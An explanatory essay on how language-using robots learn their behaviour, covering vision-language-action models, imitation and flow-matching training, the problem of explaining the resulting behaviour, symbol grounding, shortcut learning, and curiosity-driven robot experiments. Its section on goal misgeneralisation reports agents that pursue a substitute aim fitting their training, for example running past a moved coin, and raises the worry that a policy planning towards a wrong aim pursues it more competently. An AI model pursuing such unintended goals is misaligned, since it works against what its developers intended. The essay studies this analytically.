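# How language-using robots acquire their behaviour, and what their developers can explain about it

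## How a robot comes to act on language

A language-using robot takes spoken or written instructions and responds with movement. It may be an arm bolted to a kitchen counter, a humanoid in a warehouse, or a tabletop figure that chats and nods. For decades engineers wrote the rules that linked what such a machine sensed to what it did. They chose by hand the visual features a camera system should pick out and the geometry that turned those features into motor commands. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) dates the shift away from this approach to the mid-2010s, when robots began to learn the whole path from images to actions. Roboticists call the learned function a policy. It turns sensor readings, and an instruction if there is one, into movements. A policy comes from a training procedure rather than hand-written rules.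 The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the policy's output resembles the examples in the training data.

A robot's actions are harder to explain when they come from a learned policy than when they come from rules an engineer wrote. The engineer can point to the rule behind an action, but the developer of a learned policy has a dataset, a training procedure and a very large file of numbers, and needs further work to find out from these why the gripper moved left.

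The most prominent learned policies that take language are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a language instruction and output robot actions. The name comes from the Google system presented in *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2023). *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes its development. Google already had PaLM-E, a model trained on images and text that could output an English command such as "move the blue block to the left", which a second, smaller model on the robot turned into motion. The RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the motion itself as a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". After the leading 1, three numbers gave the gripper's target position, three its rotation, and the last how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera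 sent a new picture, and the model produced a new string. One task could take dozens of these rounds.

In RT-2's best-known test, researchers put a Coke can on a counter beside framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift and typed "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot moved the can to Swift's photograph.

VLAs have since become better at moving. Google's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), from July 2026, describes control "from feet to fingertips", and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) followed that November. The example below is π0.7, made by Physical Intelligence, which five roboticists from Google co-founded. I chose it because Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how it was built, in *π0.7*.

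### One instruction, step by step

When someone types "put the cup on the plate", the robot sends π0.7 the sentence, the current angles of its joints, and pictures from up to four cameras. One camera faces forward, one is on each wrist, and sometimes there is one at the rear. Each camera can also supply up to six recent frames, taken one second apart.

All of this goes first into the backbone, the part of a VLA that its developers take from a vision-language model already trained on images and text. In π0.7 the backbone is Google's Gemma 3, with about 4 billion weights. An image encoder converts the pictures into lists of numbers in the same format the network uses for words, so the word "cup" and the patch of image showing the cup can be part of one sequence. Each layer of the network in turn then combines these lists. The numbers the layers compute are called activations and, unlike the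 weights, they change with each input.

The action expert, a smaller network of 860 million weights, then reads the backbone's activations and turns them into motor commands. It outputs 50 commands at once, called a "chunk". Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before switching to a new chunk computed from newer pictures. If the cup slips, the newer pictures show a fallen cup and the next chunk starts from there. Executing more of each chunk would leave the arm acting on an outdated view of the table for longer.

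For longer jobs, a further component built on the same architecture outputs subtasks in words, such as "open the fridge door" as part of "clean the kitchen". A person can supply the subtasks instead. Only activations pass between the backbone and the action expert, so the subtask text is one of the few places where a developer can read an intermediate step in plain language.

Developers join the two parts in different ways. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares π0.5, an earlier model in Physical Intelligence's series, with Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the action expert runs alongside the backbone and shares its attention layers, where each element of the sequence can draw on the others. GR00T N1.7 has a separate action module, whose 32 layers alternate between reading the backbone's output and processing the movement itself. By default,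 the module reads the language part only at every fourth layer. Neither model has a dedicated component that matches words to objects, so any connection between the word "cup" and the cup must come from the backbone's earlier training or from how later robot training changed the backbone.

### Where the weights come from

The first stage of training involves no robot. A network learns from text and images, mostly from the web, to produce text that fits the preceding text and the picture. Robot developers usually start with a model that has already been trained this way. For example, π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), an ancestor of π0.7, was built from PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion weights. The action expert in π0 started with random weights.

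In the second stage, the network learns to imitate demonstrations. People operate robots by remote control while the system records the camera images, the joint movements and the instruction. Lee reports that workers recorded more than 130,000 of these demonstrations for RT-2, using 13 robots in three test kitchens over 17 months. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, including their own recordings from 7 robot configurations on 68 tasks. Annotators had labelled some of this material in segments of about two seconds, so the model was trained on phrases for small movements as well as names for whole tasks.

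The objective in this stage is short enough to write out:

maximise the average, over the dataset, of log πθ(a | o, ℓ)

Here θ stands for the weights, o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction and a for the movement the human operator made. πθ(a | o, ℓ) is the probability the policy gives to that movement, given the observation and instruction. If this probability is 0.2, its logarithm is −1.61; if an adjustment of the weights raises the probability to 0.6, the logarithm rises to −0.51. Training consists of a huge number of such adjustments.

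The formula has no term for whether the cup reached the plate, so a clumsy demonstration counts as much as a good one unless the data are marked to distinguish them. It also does not specifically reward attention to language. If every kitchen scene in the data came with the same instruction, the policy could score perfectly while ignoring ℓ.

RT-2 could use this objective directly, since its movements were strings with a countable number of options. Smooth motion has no such list, and many current VLAs use flow matching instead, a method that trains the action expert to turn random noise into a movement. Take a single number, the sideways motion of the gripper in centimetres, and suppose the operator moved it 0.8 to the right. The training procedure draws a random number, say −0.4, and a random time t between 0 and 1, say 0.25, and mixes noise and action:

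x = (1 − t) × noise + t × action = 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1

The action expert receives −0.1, the time 0.25 and the backbone's activations. The correct output is the velocity that leads from the noise to the action:

action − noise = 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2

If the expert outputs 1.0, the error is (1.0 − 1.2)² = 0.04, and the procedure adjusts the weights to shrink it. Wulff and Cangelosi give the rule in this form. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own recipe for generating movements.)

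When the robot is operating, the expert has no demonstrated action to work from, so it starts from fresh noise, outputs a velocity, moves a fraction of the way and repeats. Starting from −0.4 and covering a fifth of the distance in each step, a perfectly trained expert would pass through −0.16, 0.08, 0.32 and 0.56 and arrive at 0.80. π0.7 also takes five steps, while π0 took ten. A real chunk holds a value for every joint at each of 50 moments, so the expert does the same arithmetic on hundreds of numbers at once.

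Starting from noise helps when demonstrators disagree. Suppose there is a vase in the way, and half the operators went 0.8 to the left of it and half 0.8 to the right. A network trained to output a single movement under a squared error would settle on the average, 0, and hit the vase. With flow matching, a perfectly trained expert that starts from noise of 0.5 passes through 0.40, 0.32, 0.29 and 0.42 and ends at 0.80. From −0.5 it goes to the other side. The random draw can therefore be part of the reason the robot went left, since the same weights, pictures and sentence can produce either movement. Ai and colleagues note that flow matching optimises only an approximate lower bound on the log-probability objective.

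Fine-tuning, the third stage, is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Black and colleagues explain why they train on broad data first and polished demonstrations afterwards. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them does not learn how to recover from one. Broad, uneven data contain many recoveries, but also much slow and sloppy work. Training on both in that order produces a policy that mostly moves like the polished demonstrations but can still recover from mistakes.

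This stage is now available as a service outside the laboratory. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces that customers can upload demonstrations, fine-tune one of the company's models and run it over the network. The company says its partners repeatedly collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot, and used the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one customer, Almond, had a model that deburrs small parts using Almond's own robot. These examples are the company's showcase, so they are better evidence of how people now make robot behaviour than of how reliable that behaviour is.

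Some developers use reinforcement learning as the last stage of training. The robot attempts a task, a signal indicates how well the attempt went, and training makes the more successful actions more likely. Unlike imitation, this method optimises directly for success. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) is a VLA trained this way, and the company tested specialised versions on espresso making, box building and laundry folding.

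In practice the training stages overlap. Ai and colleagues added recordings from the reinforcement learning of that earlier model to the imitation data for π0.7, along with failed episodes, videos of people doing chores, and ordinary image-and-text exercises. A later robot can therefore learn by imitation a movement that an earlier one found by trial and error. Describing π0.7 as "trained on human demonstrations" would leave out important parts of its training data.

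### Robots built from separate parts

Social robots, which are made mainly to talk with people, are often built differently. A speech recogniser converts sound from a microphone into text. A language model takes this text and a written prompt that sets the robot's character, and outputs a reply, which a speech synthesiser voices. To move the body, the language model may add a label such as "nod" or "wave", and a program looks up the matching gesture in a set that animators made in advance. Some robots replace part of this set with a learned face controller, a network that converts the sound or text of the reply into positions for the motors behind the jaw, lips and brows.

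| Job | VLA | Social robot from separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | A separate recogniser, if the robot takes speech | Learned speech recogniser |
| Choosing the response | Learned, in backbone and action expert together | Learned language model, with a prompt that people wrote |
| Producing the movement | Learned action expert | Gestures that animators made, or a learned face controller |
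| Driving the motors | Controller that engineers designed | Controller that engineers designed |

Both kinds of robot rely heavily on learning, but they differ in how their parts connect. If a social robot waves at the wrong moment, a developer can read the transcript, the reply and the gesture label to find out which part went wrong. The recogniser may have turned "buy" into "bye", for example. The animator's file is enough to explain the wave itself. It is harder to explain why the language model chose the label, because the model is the same kind of network as a VLA's backbone. If a learned controller moves the face, there is also no animator's file to explain an odd smile.

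Many systems fall between the two designs. In PaLM-E, for example, the planning model passed English sentences to a small companion model that controlled the robot's movements. Google still develops models for a coordinating role. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents its model as an advance in "tool orchestration", which means choosing and calling other programs, and in getting several robots to work together. The more of a robot's work passes through such calls, the more of it a developer can log and read, though what happens inside each call stays as opaque as before.

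### When behaviour changes and the weights do not

If a robot behaves differently on Friday than it did on Monday, its weights may have changed, or it may have the same weights and a different input.

π0.7 shows how much the input alone can do. Its developers labelled training episodes with their speed, with a quality score from 1 to 5 and with a mark for mistakes, and put these labels into the prompt. On the running robot they always set quality to 5 and mistakes to "false". Nothing in the network changes when someone edits the score, yet the movements can, because in training a low score went with clumsy episodes and a high one with good ones.

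Coaching shows how an ability that depends on prompts can be trained into a robot's weights. Ai and colleagues had a person talk a robot through a job it had no training for, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one spoken step at a time. This didn't change the weights, so the robot could do the job only with the coach. The developers can then use the record of the coaching to fine-tune the component that outputs subtasks, so that it produces the coach's instructions unprompted. After that, the robot can do the job alone because its weights have changed, although an onlooker would see it load the air fryer in both cases.

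Social robots blur this further because many of them store notes about people. A robot that greets a returning visitor by name usually has her name in a file, which a program adds to the language model's prompt. If the file were deleted, the robot would stop greeting her by name, though it is natural to say that the robot has got to know her.

A simple way to find the source of a new behaviour is to keep the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in its training), clear the memory, restore the old prompt and repeat the instruction. If the behaviour disappears, it came from the memory or the prompt. If it remains, the likely source is the weights or a part that engineers changed by hand. A policy that starts from random noise needs several repetitions, or a fixed random draw, for a meaningful comparison. The check also requires access to the checkpoint. Physical Intelligence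 stresses that it can update the models behind its service rapidly, so a customer who fine-tunes in spring and again in summer may start from different weights each time, and identical demonstrations could produce different behaviour.

### Four things one might explain

A request to explain why a robot did something can mean any of four things, and a good answer to one may not help with the others.

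One kind of explanation describes how training produced the behaviour. The Taylor Swift test has such an explanation. Lee quotes Karol Hausman, a member of the RT-2 team, who reasoned that no robot data had contained Swift, so the link from her name to her face had to come from the internet data used to train the backbone. Stulp and colleagues class the test as early anecdotal evidence, which seems right for one demonstration with one can. They also cite better evidence from studies in which researchers removed the web training and compared the results. These studies repeatedly found that the web training matters. We can use this kind of explanation to trace where an ability came from, but not to predict which other celebrities would have worked in the test.

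Predicting a robot's behaviour means saying what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. In Physical Intelligence's data for clearing tables, rubbish always went into the rubbish bin and dishes into the dish bin. Ai and colleagues asked what would happen if someone told the robot to do the reverse. A person who knew the data well might have expected it to keep sorting as before, since models trained on such one-sided data often ignore the instruction. π0.7 followed the reversed instruction much better than its predecessors did. The developers had designed it to follow language more closely, but they still ran the test to learn whether it would do so here.

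An explanation of internal cause identifies the computation inside the network that produced a given action. To look for this computation, Wulff and Cangelosi altered instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and then replaced the activations of one layer with those from a run on the original sentence. The layers where this replacement changes the output most carry information that the action depends on. They found such layers in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but in different places. They caution that their method can establish whether and where language influences the action, but not whether the model interpreted the words correctly.

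The last is the direction of development, or what further training is turning the system into. Stulp and colleagues describe how fine-tuning a whole VLA on robot movements can weaken its backbone's ability to follow language. Physical Intelligence guards against this in its later models by stopping the action expert's error signals from altering the backbone. Without such a safeguard, a developer who watched only the quality of the movements would see steady progress. They would notice the decline only if they also compared how well successive checkpoints followed instructions.

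## What theory predicts learned behaviour will become

Suppose a robot arm learns from a thousand demonstrations in which a red cup stands on the left of a tray and the instruction is "pick up the cup". Afterwards the arm picks up the cup each time. It may have learned which objects the word "cup" covers, or to grasp whatever is on the tray, or to close its gripper at one spot on the left. Any of these would explain its success, but they lead to different behaviour once someone moves the cup or puts a bowl next to it.

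Three groups of researchers have theorised about what learned behaviour will become. Philosophers and roboticists who work on symbol grounding ask how a machine's words could come to mean anything. Researchers on shortcut learning ask when a policy needs to use words at all to do well in training. AI safety researchers study goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that fits its training data but differs from the one its developers intended.

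### Words tied to sensing and acting

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares the rule-based programs of its day to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unfamiliar sign using others, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Similarly, the programs' symbols meant something to the people who read them, but inside the program they were connected only to other symbols.

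Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A system first needs what he called iconic representations, internal copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors. It can use these to judge how alike two views are, but not to name anything, because there are too many copies and they blend into one another. To name things, it needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish a horse, say, from anything easily confused with one. Harnad thought a neural network could learn these features from labelled examples. Grounded names can then be combined to define new ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first sight.

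On this view, the arm with the red cup has little chance of learning "cup". Harnad's learner works out the right features by comparing things it might confuse, and the arm has only encountered one object in one place. With more varied experience, the system should form categories that match what it can sense and do, and it should be able to use its words in new combinations. A robot that has learned to push blue balls and lift red cubes should be able to follow the instruction "push the red cube". Harnad doubted that a neural network alone could do this, because he thought networks could ground names but lacked a way to combine them by rule. He therefore proposed a hybrid of networks and symbols. A VLA that reliably followed such new instructions would be evidence against his doubt about networks alone.

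Luc Steels, who ran language experiments on Sony's robots, set a stricter standard. He wanted robots to draw their own distinctions because a task requires them, and to settle on words among themselves. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) points out that Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could already obey commands about rooms and pyramids, but its designers had programmed every link between word and world. Later robots learned such links from labelled examples, but people chose the examples and supplied the words, so in Steels's view the meaning still came from people.

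His method was the guessing game, which *Language Games for Autonomous Robots* (Steels, 2001) describes step by step. A speaker picks an object, finds a category that separates it from the other objects in view, and says the word with the highest score for that category in its own vocabulary. The listener looks up the word and points to the object that fits best. If the listener points to the right object, both raise the score of the link they used between word and category and lower the scores of competing links. If it points to the wrong one, both lower the score of the link they used, and the speaker shows which object it meant. A listener that doesn't know the word stores a guess at its meaning with a starting score.

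In the Talking Heads experiment, software agents took turns in robot bodies, each a movable camera facing coloured shapes on a whiteboard. Over three months they played close to half a million games and produced thousands of words, of which about 300 became a stable core. Human owners could teach their agents words, so the vocabulary was only partly independent of human language. The agents chose which distinctions between shapes to use, but they built them from measurements that engineers had programmed, such as whether a shape lay to the left of the average position.

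Robotics researchers in Japan developed the social side further. In *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015) call Harnad's problem ill-posed because it assumes that a machine starts with a ready-made set of symbols that must then be attached to the world. They argue that human words have no fixed inventory and that no individual's internal categories quite match the shared language. They want robots to discover categories and words from sight, touch and sound without labels, and to keep adjusting both with the people around them. Jun Tani's group pursues a related idea within a framework called active inference, using networks that learn to predict what a robot will sense as it acts.

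A VLA falls well short of Steels's standard, because people wrote its instructions and performed its demonstrations. Its backbone also learned most of its words from text and images before it was connected to a body. Philosophers disagree about whether those words mean anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's link to the senses neither solves his own problem nor helps with neural networks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes up Anders Søgaard's suggestion that words may be grounded through structure, because words that are close together inside a language model are also closely connected in human minds. For a developer, Harnad's behavioural test is more useful than settling this dispute. He asked whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its words refer to, and granted that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning.

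### When the scene gives the task away

Even a network that could ground its words may gain nothing from using them. How much an imitation-trained policy gains from reading the instruction depends on its training data. The limit on that gain takes a few lines to derive, and *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) both give the argument.

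Let A be the movement, L the instruction and V what the cameras see. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. It is 0 for a certainty and log k for k equally likely options. H(A | V) is the uncertainty about the movement that remains after seeing the picture, and H(A | V, L) is what remains after also reading the instruction. The loss is the negative of the average log-probability that imitation training maximises. A policy that only sees can't get its average loss below H(A | V), while one that also reads can get down to H(A | V, L). The most that words can save is the difference, which information theorists call the conditional mutual information:

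I(A; L | V) = H(A | V) − H(A | V, L)

This quantity is symmetric. The instruction reveals exactly as much about the movement as the movement reveals about the instruction, so it also holds that

I(A; L | V) = H(L | V) − H(L | V, A)

The last term is an uncertainty about which sentence someone gave, and it can't fall below zero. Therefore

I(A; L | V) ≤ H(L | V)

Words can improve the training score by no more than the uncertainty about the instruction that the picture leaves open.

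If each scene has only one instruction, k = 1 and the limit is log 1 = 0. This is true of the arm with the red cup, so reading the sentence doesn't reduce its loss. If a scene has ten equally likely instructions, the limit is log 10 = 2.30. If each of the ten calls for a different movement, a policy that ignores the sentence can do no better than give each movement a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of 2.30. A policy that uses the sentence can give the correct movement a probability approaching 1, so its loss approaches 0 and the reduction approaches the full 2.30. If the ten instructions instead form five pairs, and both instructions in a pair call for the same movement, such as "lift the cup" and "pick up the mug", the reduction drops to log 5 = 1.61.

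Xu and colleagues trace the problem to an imbalance in how people record robot data. Each episode supplies many pairs of pictures and movements but only one instruction. At 50 movements a second, with a picture for each, a ten-second recording would yield 500 pairs and one instruction. They argue that this pushes the policy towards visual cues. The count alone can't be the reason, since a scene with ten tasks also has one instruction per episode, and there the instruction greatly improves prediction. The larger reason is that the pictures reveal the task as the episode goes on. Once the gripper is at the drawer handle, the policy can predict the next movements without the instruction. If only the first 50 of the 500 pictures leave all ten tasks open, the instruction can reduce the average loss by at most 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23. Yet the movements in that first second determine whether the robot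 does the right task.

Lian and colleagues tested the argument by training a VLA with the instructions removed. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with language instructions, and compared the model's success rate with that of a model trained normally.

| LIBERO subset | Tasks per scene | Pictures only | Pictures and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 90.2% | 97.8% |
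| Object | One | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | One | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | Several | 9.8% | 97.4% |

A policy that guessed among ten equally likely tasks and carried out each guess perfectly would succeed 10% of the time. The results fit the derivation well, but they don't establish that VLAs ignore language. On the first three subsets, they show that a policy can succeed without words, but not whether a normally trained policy uses them. On the Goal subset, ordinary training clearly taught the policy to use words.

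The same is true of their experiment with two large collections of robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The pictures-only model reached a loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the full model. Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable, although the first is over 60% higher. In unfamiliar simulated scenes the pictures-only model almost never succeeded, which they take as the key evidence for the shortcut. But a model of the same design, trained in the ordinary way with instructions, succeeded in 55.2% of attempts there, so it had evidently not learned to rely on pictures alone.

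The theory is weak where it infers that a policy will ignore words because they reduce the loss only slightly. Xu and colleagues argue that a pictures-only policy is simpler, so training ends up there. *APT* (2026) adds that the action expert starts untrained, which biases learning towards the visual solution. Both claims are plausible, but they concern how training tends to proceed and do not follow from the inequality. When k = 1, a policy that follows every instruction and one that ignores them all have the same loss, because the data contain no scene in which they would act differently. Lian and colleagues go further and say that a gain of zero prevents the model from learning any dependence on language beyond what the picture already supplies. That seems too strong, because a policy can get such a dependence from the backbone or from other tasks, as π0.7 may have done when it followed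 the reversed instruction for clearing the table.

Shortcut theory predicts that if a scene had only one task in training, removing the instruction should barely change the robot's behaviour, and the robot should often do the old task when given a new instruction. Both effects should shrink as the number of tasks per scene grows. A developer can estimate the risk that a robot will ignore instructions before training it, by checking how well a simple classifier predicts the instruction from the picture.

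Xu and colleagues' remedy separates the two jobs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a movement given picture and instruction is proportional to

p(a | v) × p(ℓ | v, a)

The first factor is how likely people are to make each movement in this scene, and the second is how well the sentence fits that movement. Suppose the picture gives "bowl to stove" and "bowl to drawer" a probability of 0.5 each, and the sentence "put the bowl on the stove" fits the first movement with 0.9 and the second with 0.1. Multiplying the factors and rescaling gives the stove movement a probability of 0.9. Xu and colleagues train the movement part without words, freeze it, and then train a further part that takes in the sentence, so that using the words is the main way left to reduce the loss. This method can't supply information that is missing from the data. If every movement in a scene came with the same sentence,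 the second factor would be the same for all of them and wouldn't change their probabilities. They acknowledge that the language part needs varied instructions to avoid falling back into the shortcut.

### Two aims that fit the same data

A policy that responds to the word "cup" may still have learned to associate it with the wrong thing. If the cup was on the left of the tray in every demonstration, "go to the cup" and "go to the left of the tray" fit the demonstrations equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which of them training produces depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies, known as inductive biases, and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

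Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where developers train for the wrong objective. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the training objective is correct.

The best-known demonstrations come from video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to run through levels full of obstacles and collect a coin, the only thing that earned a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

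A little variety in training isn't always enough. In a maze game, the same team trained a mouse to reach cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept heading for the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Varying the cheese's position within an area around the corner helped, but the mouse relied on location until that area was quite large. Another mouse learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape.

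These agents learned from rewards, whereas most VLAs learn mainly by imitation, but the problem also occurs outside reward learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When Gopher was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first".

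Theory predicts that a robot arm trained with a cup always in one place may still reach smoothly for that place after someone moves the cup. Developers can find out whether the arm learned to reach for the cup or for the place only by testing it with the cup somewhere else. More demonstrations with the cup in its usual place can't show the difference, and neither can a perfect score on them.

Even then, an arm that closes its gripper on empty air might be replaying a memorised motion without aiming at anything. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by comparing how well a path is explained by the pursuit of some reward and by a fixed policy with no aim. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point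 changed. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. An arm could be tested in roughly the same way by starting it from a new position. If it is aiming at the old place, it should still get there, but if it is replaying a memorised motion, it should end up somewhere else.

### What the theories leave open

Developers cannot use any of these theories to predict which solution a particular network will learn. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary but not sufficient conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a substitute aim must match the intended one in training but differ from it later. They expect networks to tend to learn easier aims, but which aims are easier depends on the network. A backbone that already recognises cups may learn "go to the cup" more easily than "go to the left",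 while an untrained action expert may not. One policy can also learn different solutions for different words, if cups appear in many places in the training data but the drawer is always in the same place.

Theory is even less help in deciding whether a present robot policy has goals in any strong sense. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally or desires to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues also use "goal" for a pattern of behaviour, and say that their experiments do not show a network running its own internal search for ways to achieve an objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) instead discusses goals that a network represents internally. The difference matters in practice because, if a policy uses an internal model of the world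 to plan towards a wrong aim, improving that model can make it pursue the aim more competently.

The experiments give reason for caution about assuming a single inner goal. Training in the coin game used a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, where the coin used to be. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin. Shah and colleagues found an aim that was a matter of degree. They trained an agent in short games where monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and so collected fewer of the apples that earned its reward, though it pursued shields less consistently than it would have if they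 had been its only aim.

The people who demonstrate tasks for a VLA trained by imitation have aims, so a robot that closely copies their movements will look purposeful in situations the data cover, whatever its network computes. Harnad warned in 1990 that behaviour one can interpret as purposeful need not be purposeful, and this applies to a robot arm reaching for a cup.

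## Experiments with robots that learn words and actions from scratch

A small robot whose network starts with random weights is easier to study than a VLA built on a pretrained backbone. Researchers can record all the data it learns from, save the network as often as they like, and repeat the whole training with one thing changed. Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) builds such robots to study how words and actions might develop together.

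*Curiosity-Driven Co-Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025; revised version published in *Science Advances*, July 2026) describes a robot that exists only in a physics simulator. It looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels and an arm that swings sideways and upwards. It has a 16-by-16-pixel camera that registers colour and distance, 16 touch sensors, and readings of the arm's joint angles and speeds. Each command combines one of six verbs ("watch", "be near", "touch the top", "push forward", "push left" and "push right") with one of six colours and one of five shapes, as in "push left green cone". The researchers trained the robot on 60 of the 180 possible commands and kept the rest for testing. The robot receives the words as numerical codes, so it doesn't have to recognise speech.

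In each attempt, the simulator places two objects at random, including the one named in the command, and the robot has 30 steps to carry the command out. Fixed rules define success. "Watch" means facing the object from 6 to 10 metres away for six steps in a row. "Push left" means moving the object more than 20 centimetres to the left while the wheels stay below half speed, so that the arm has to do the pushing. The robot earns a reward only for achieving the commanded goal, but a second stream of words, the feedback voice, names any goal it achieves, commanded or not. After each attempt, the program trains the network on 32 stored attempts, which completes one epoch. Tinker and colleagues ran ten robots of the same design, each with different random numbers, for 60,000 epochs.

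With two objects and six verbs, up to 12 commands are possible in any scene, so a robot has to use the words to do well. In three of the LIBERO subsets, a robot could infer the task from the image alone.

### How curiosity enters the objective

The network contains a forward model that predicts the next sensor readings, an actor that chooses the movement, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. At each step, the forward model computes two internal estimates of the situation for each sense. The prior, p, uses only the past and the movement the robot has just made. The posterior, q, also uses the new sensor reading. Both estimates are bell curves, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q ‖ p), measures how much the new reading changed the estimate.

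OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* explains the idea with food. Someone who bites into a small dark square expecting chocolate has nothing to revise if it tastes of chocolate, but has to revise their estimate a lot if it turns out to be liquorice.

When both curves have a spread of 1, D is half the squared distance between their centres. For example, if the prior for touch is centred at 0 and the robot's first collision with a pillar moves the posterior's centre to 2, then D = ½ × 2² = 2.

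Training adjusts the forward model's weights to minimise what the theory calls evidence free energy:

F = D(q ‖ p) − E[log p(next reading)]

The second part measures how well the model predicts the sensors. Without it, the network could reduce D to 0 by ignoring its sensors, so that the posterior always stayed equal to the prior. To lower both parts, the network has to predict the contact. If practice moves the prior to 1.8, D falls to ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.

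A separate step of training adjusts the actor's weights to minimise expected free energy:

G = −η D(q ‖ p) − r − α H(π)

Here r is the reward for carrying out the command, and H(π) is the entropy of the actor's choice of movements, so the actor is also rewarded for varied movement. The factors η and α weight curiosity and variety, respectively. D now has a minus sign, so the actor lowers G by making D larger. The researchers set η to 1 for touch, so the actor gets a curiosity reward of 2 for the first collision and 0.02 for a collision after practice. They set η to 0.3 for the feedback voice and 0.03 for vision.

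The forward model therefore learns to reduce the same quantity that the actor is rewarded for increasing. These aims don't conflict, because they change different weights. The actor is rewarded for events that the forward model can't yet predict, but training on those events makes them predictable. The reward then fades, and only something new can restore it. The critic also counts expected later rewards, so driving towards a pillar can have value before the robot touches it.

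Both formulas come from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston that treats perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy. In the theory, an agent acts to bring about the sensations it prefers. Tinker and colleagues replaced that preference with their own reward for carrying out commands, so they chose what counts as success, although the robot explores without step-by-step guidance.

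### Memorised commands come before new combinations

At the end of training, robots with curiosity about all their senses, including the feedback voice, succeeded in 85.1% of tests on untrained commands. Robots without curiosity (η set to 0) managed 41%, according to Herald Business. When Tinker and colleagues trained robots without curiosity for twice as long, these reached 80.8%. They conclude that curiosity is not strictly necessary for combination and mainly speeds up learning. The gain was greatest on complex tasks such as pushing, where the robot must find the right object, drive to it and push it the right way, according to OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026).

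Halfway through training, the curious robots often knocked objects over, although no command required it. OIST's announcement calls this behaviour play-like. The training objective explains it well enough, because it rewards the actor for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as an object toppling.

The forward model may matter more than curiosity. Tinker and colleagues also trained a standard reinforcement-learning network that had memory but no forward model. It almost never succeeded when trained on all six verbs, whereas the robots with a forward model but no curiosity reached 41% and then 80.8%. However, the standard network was somewhat smaller, and the researchers say they did not design the study to rank methods.

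The standard network reached about 59% on only three verbs ("watch", "be near" and "push forward"), but a robot could succeed about half the time without telling these verbs apart. An attempt ends only when the robot achieves the goal or runs out of steps, so it can do something else first and still succeed. Holding all three goals long enough to count takes 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 of the 30 steps. A robot that picked one of the two objects at random, faced it, drove up to it and pushed it could therefore satisfy any of the three verbs whenever it had picked the right object. This strategy is unlikely to explain 85.1% across six verbs, and the researchers' video shows fully trained robots reaching their goals quickly, but it makes middling scores hard to interpret.

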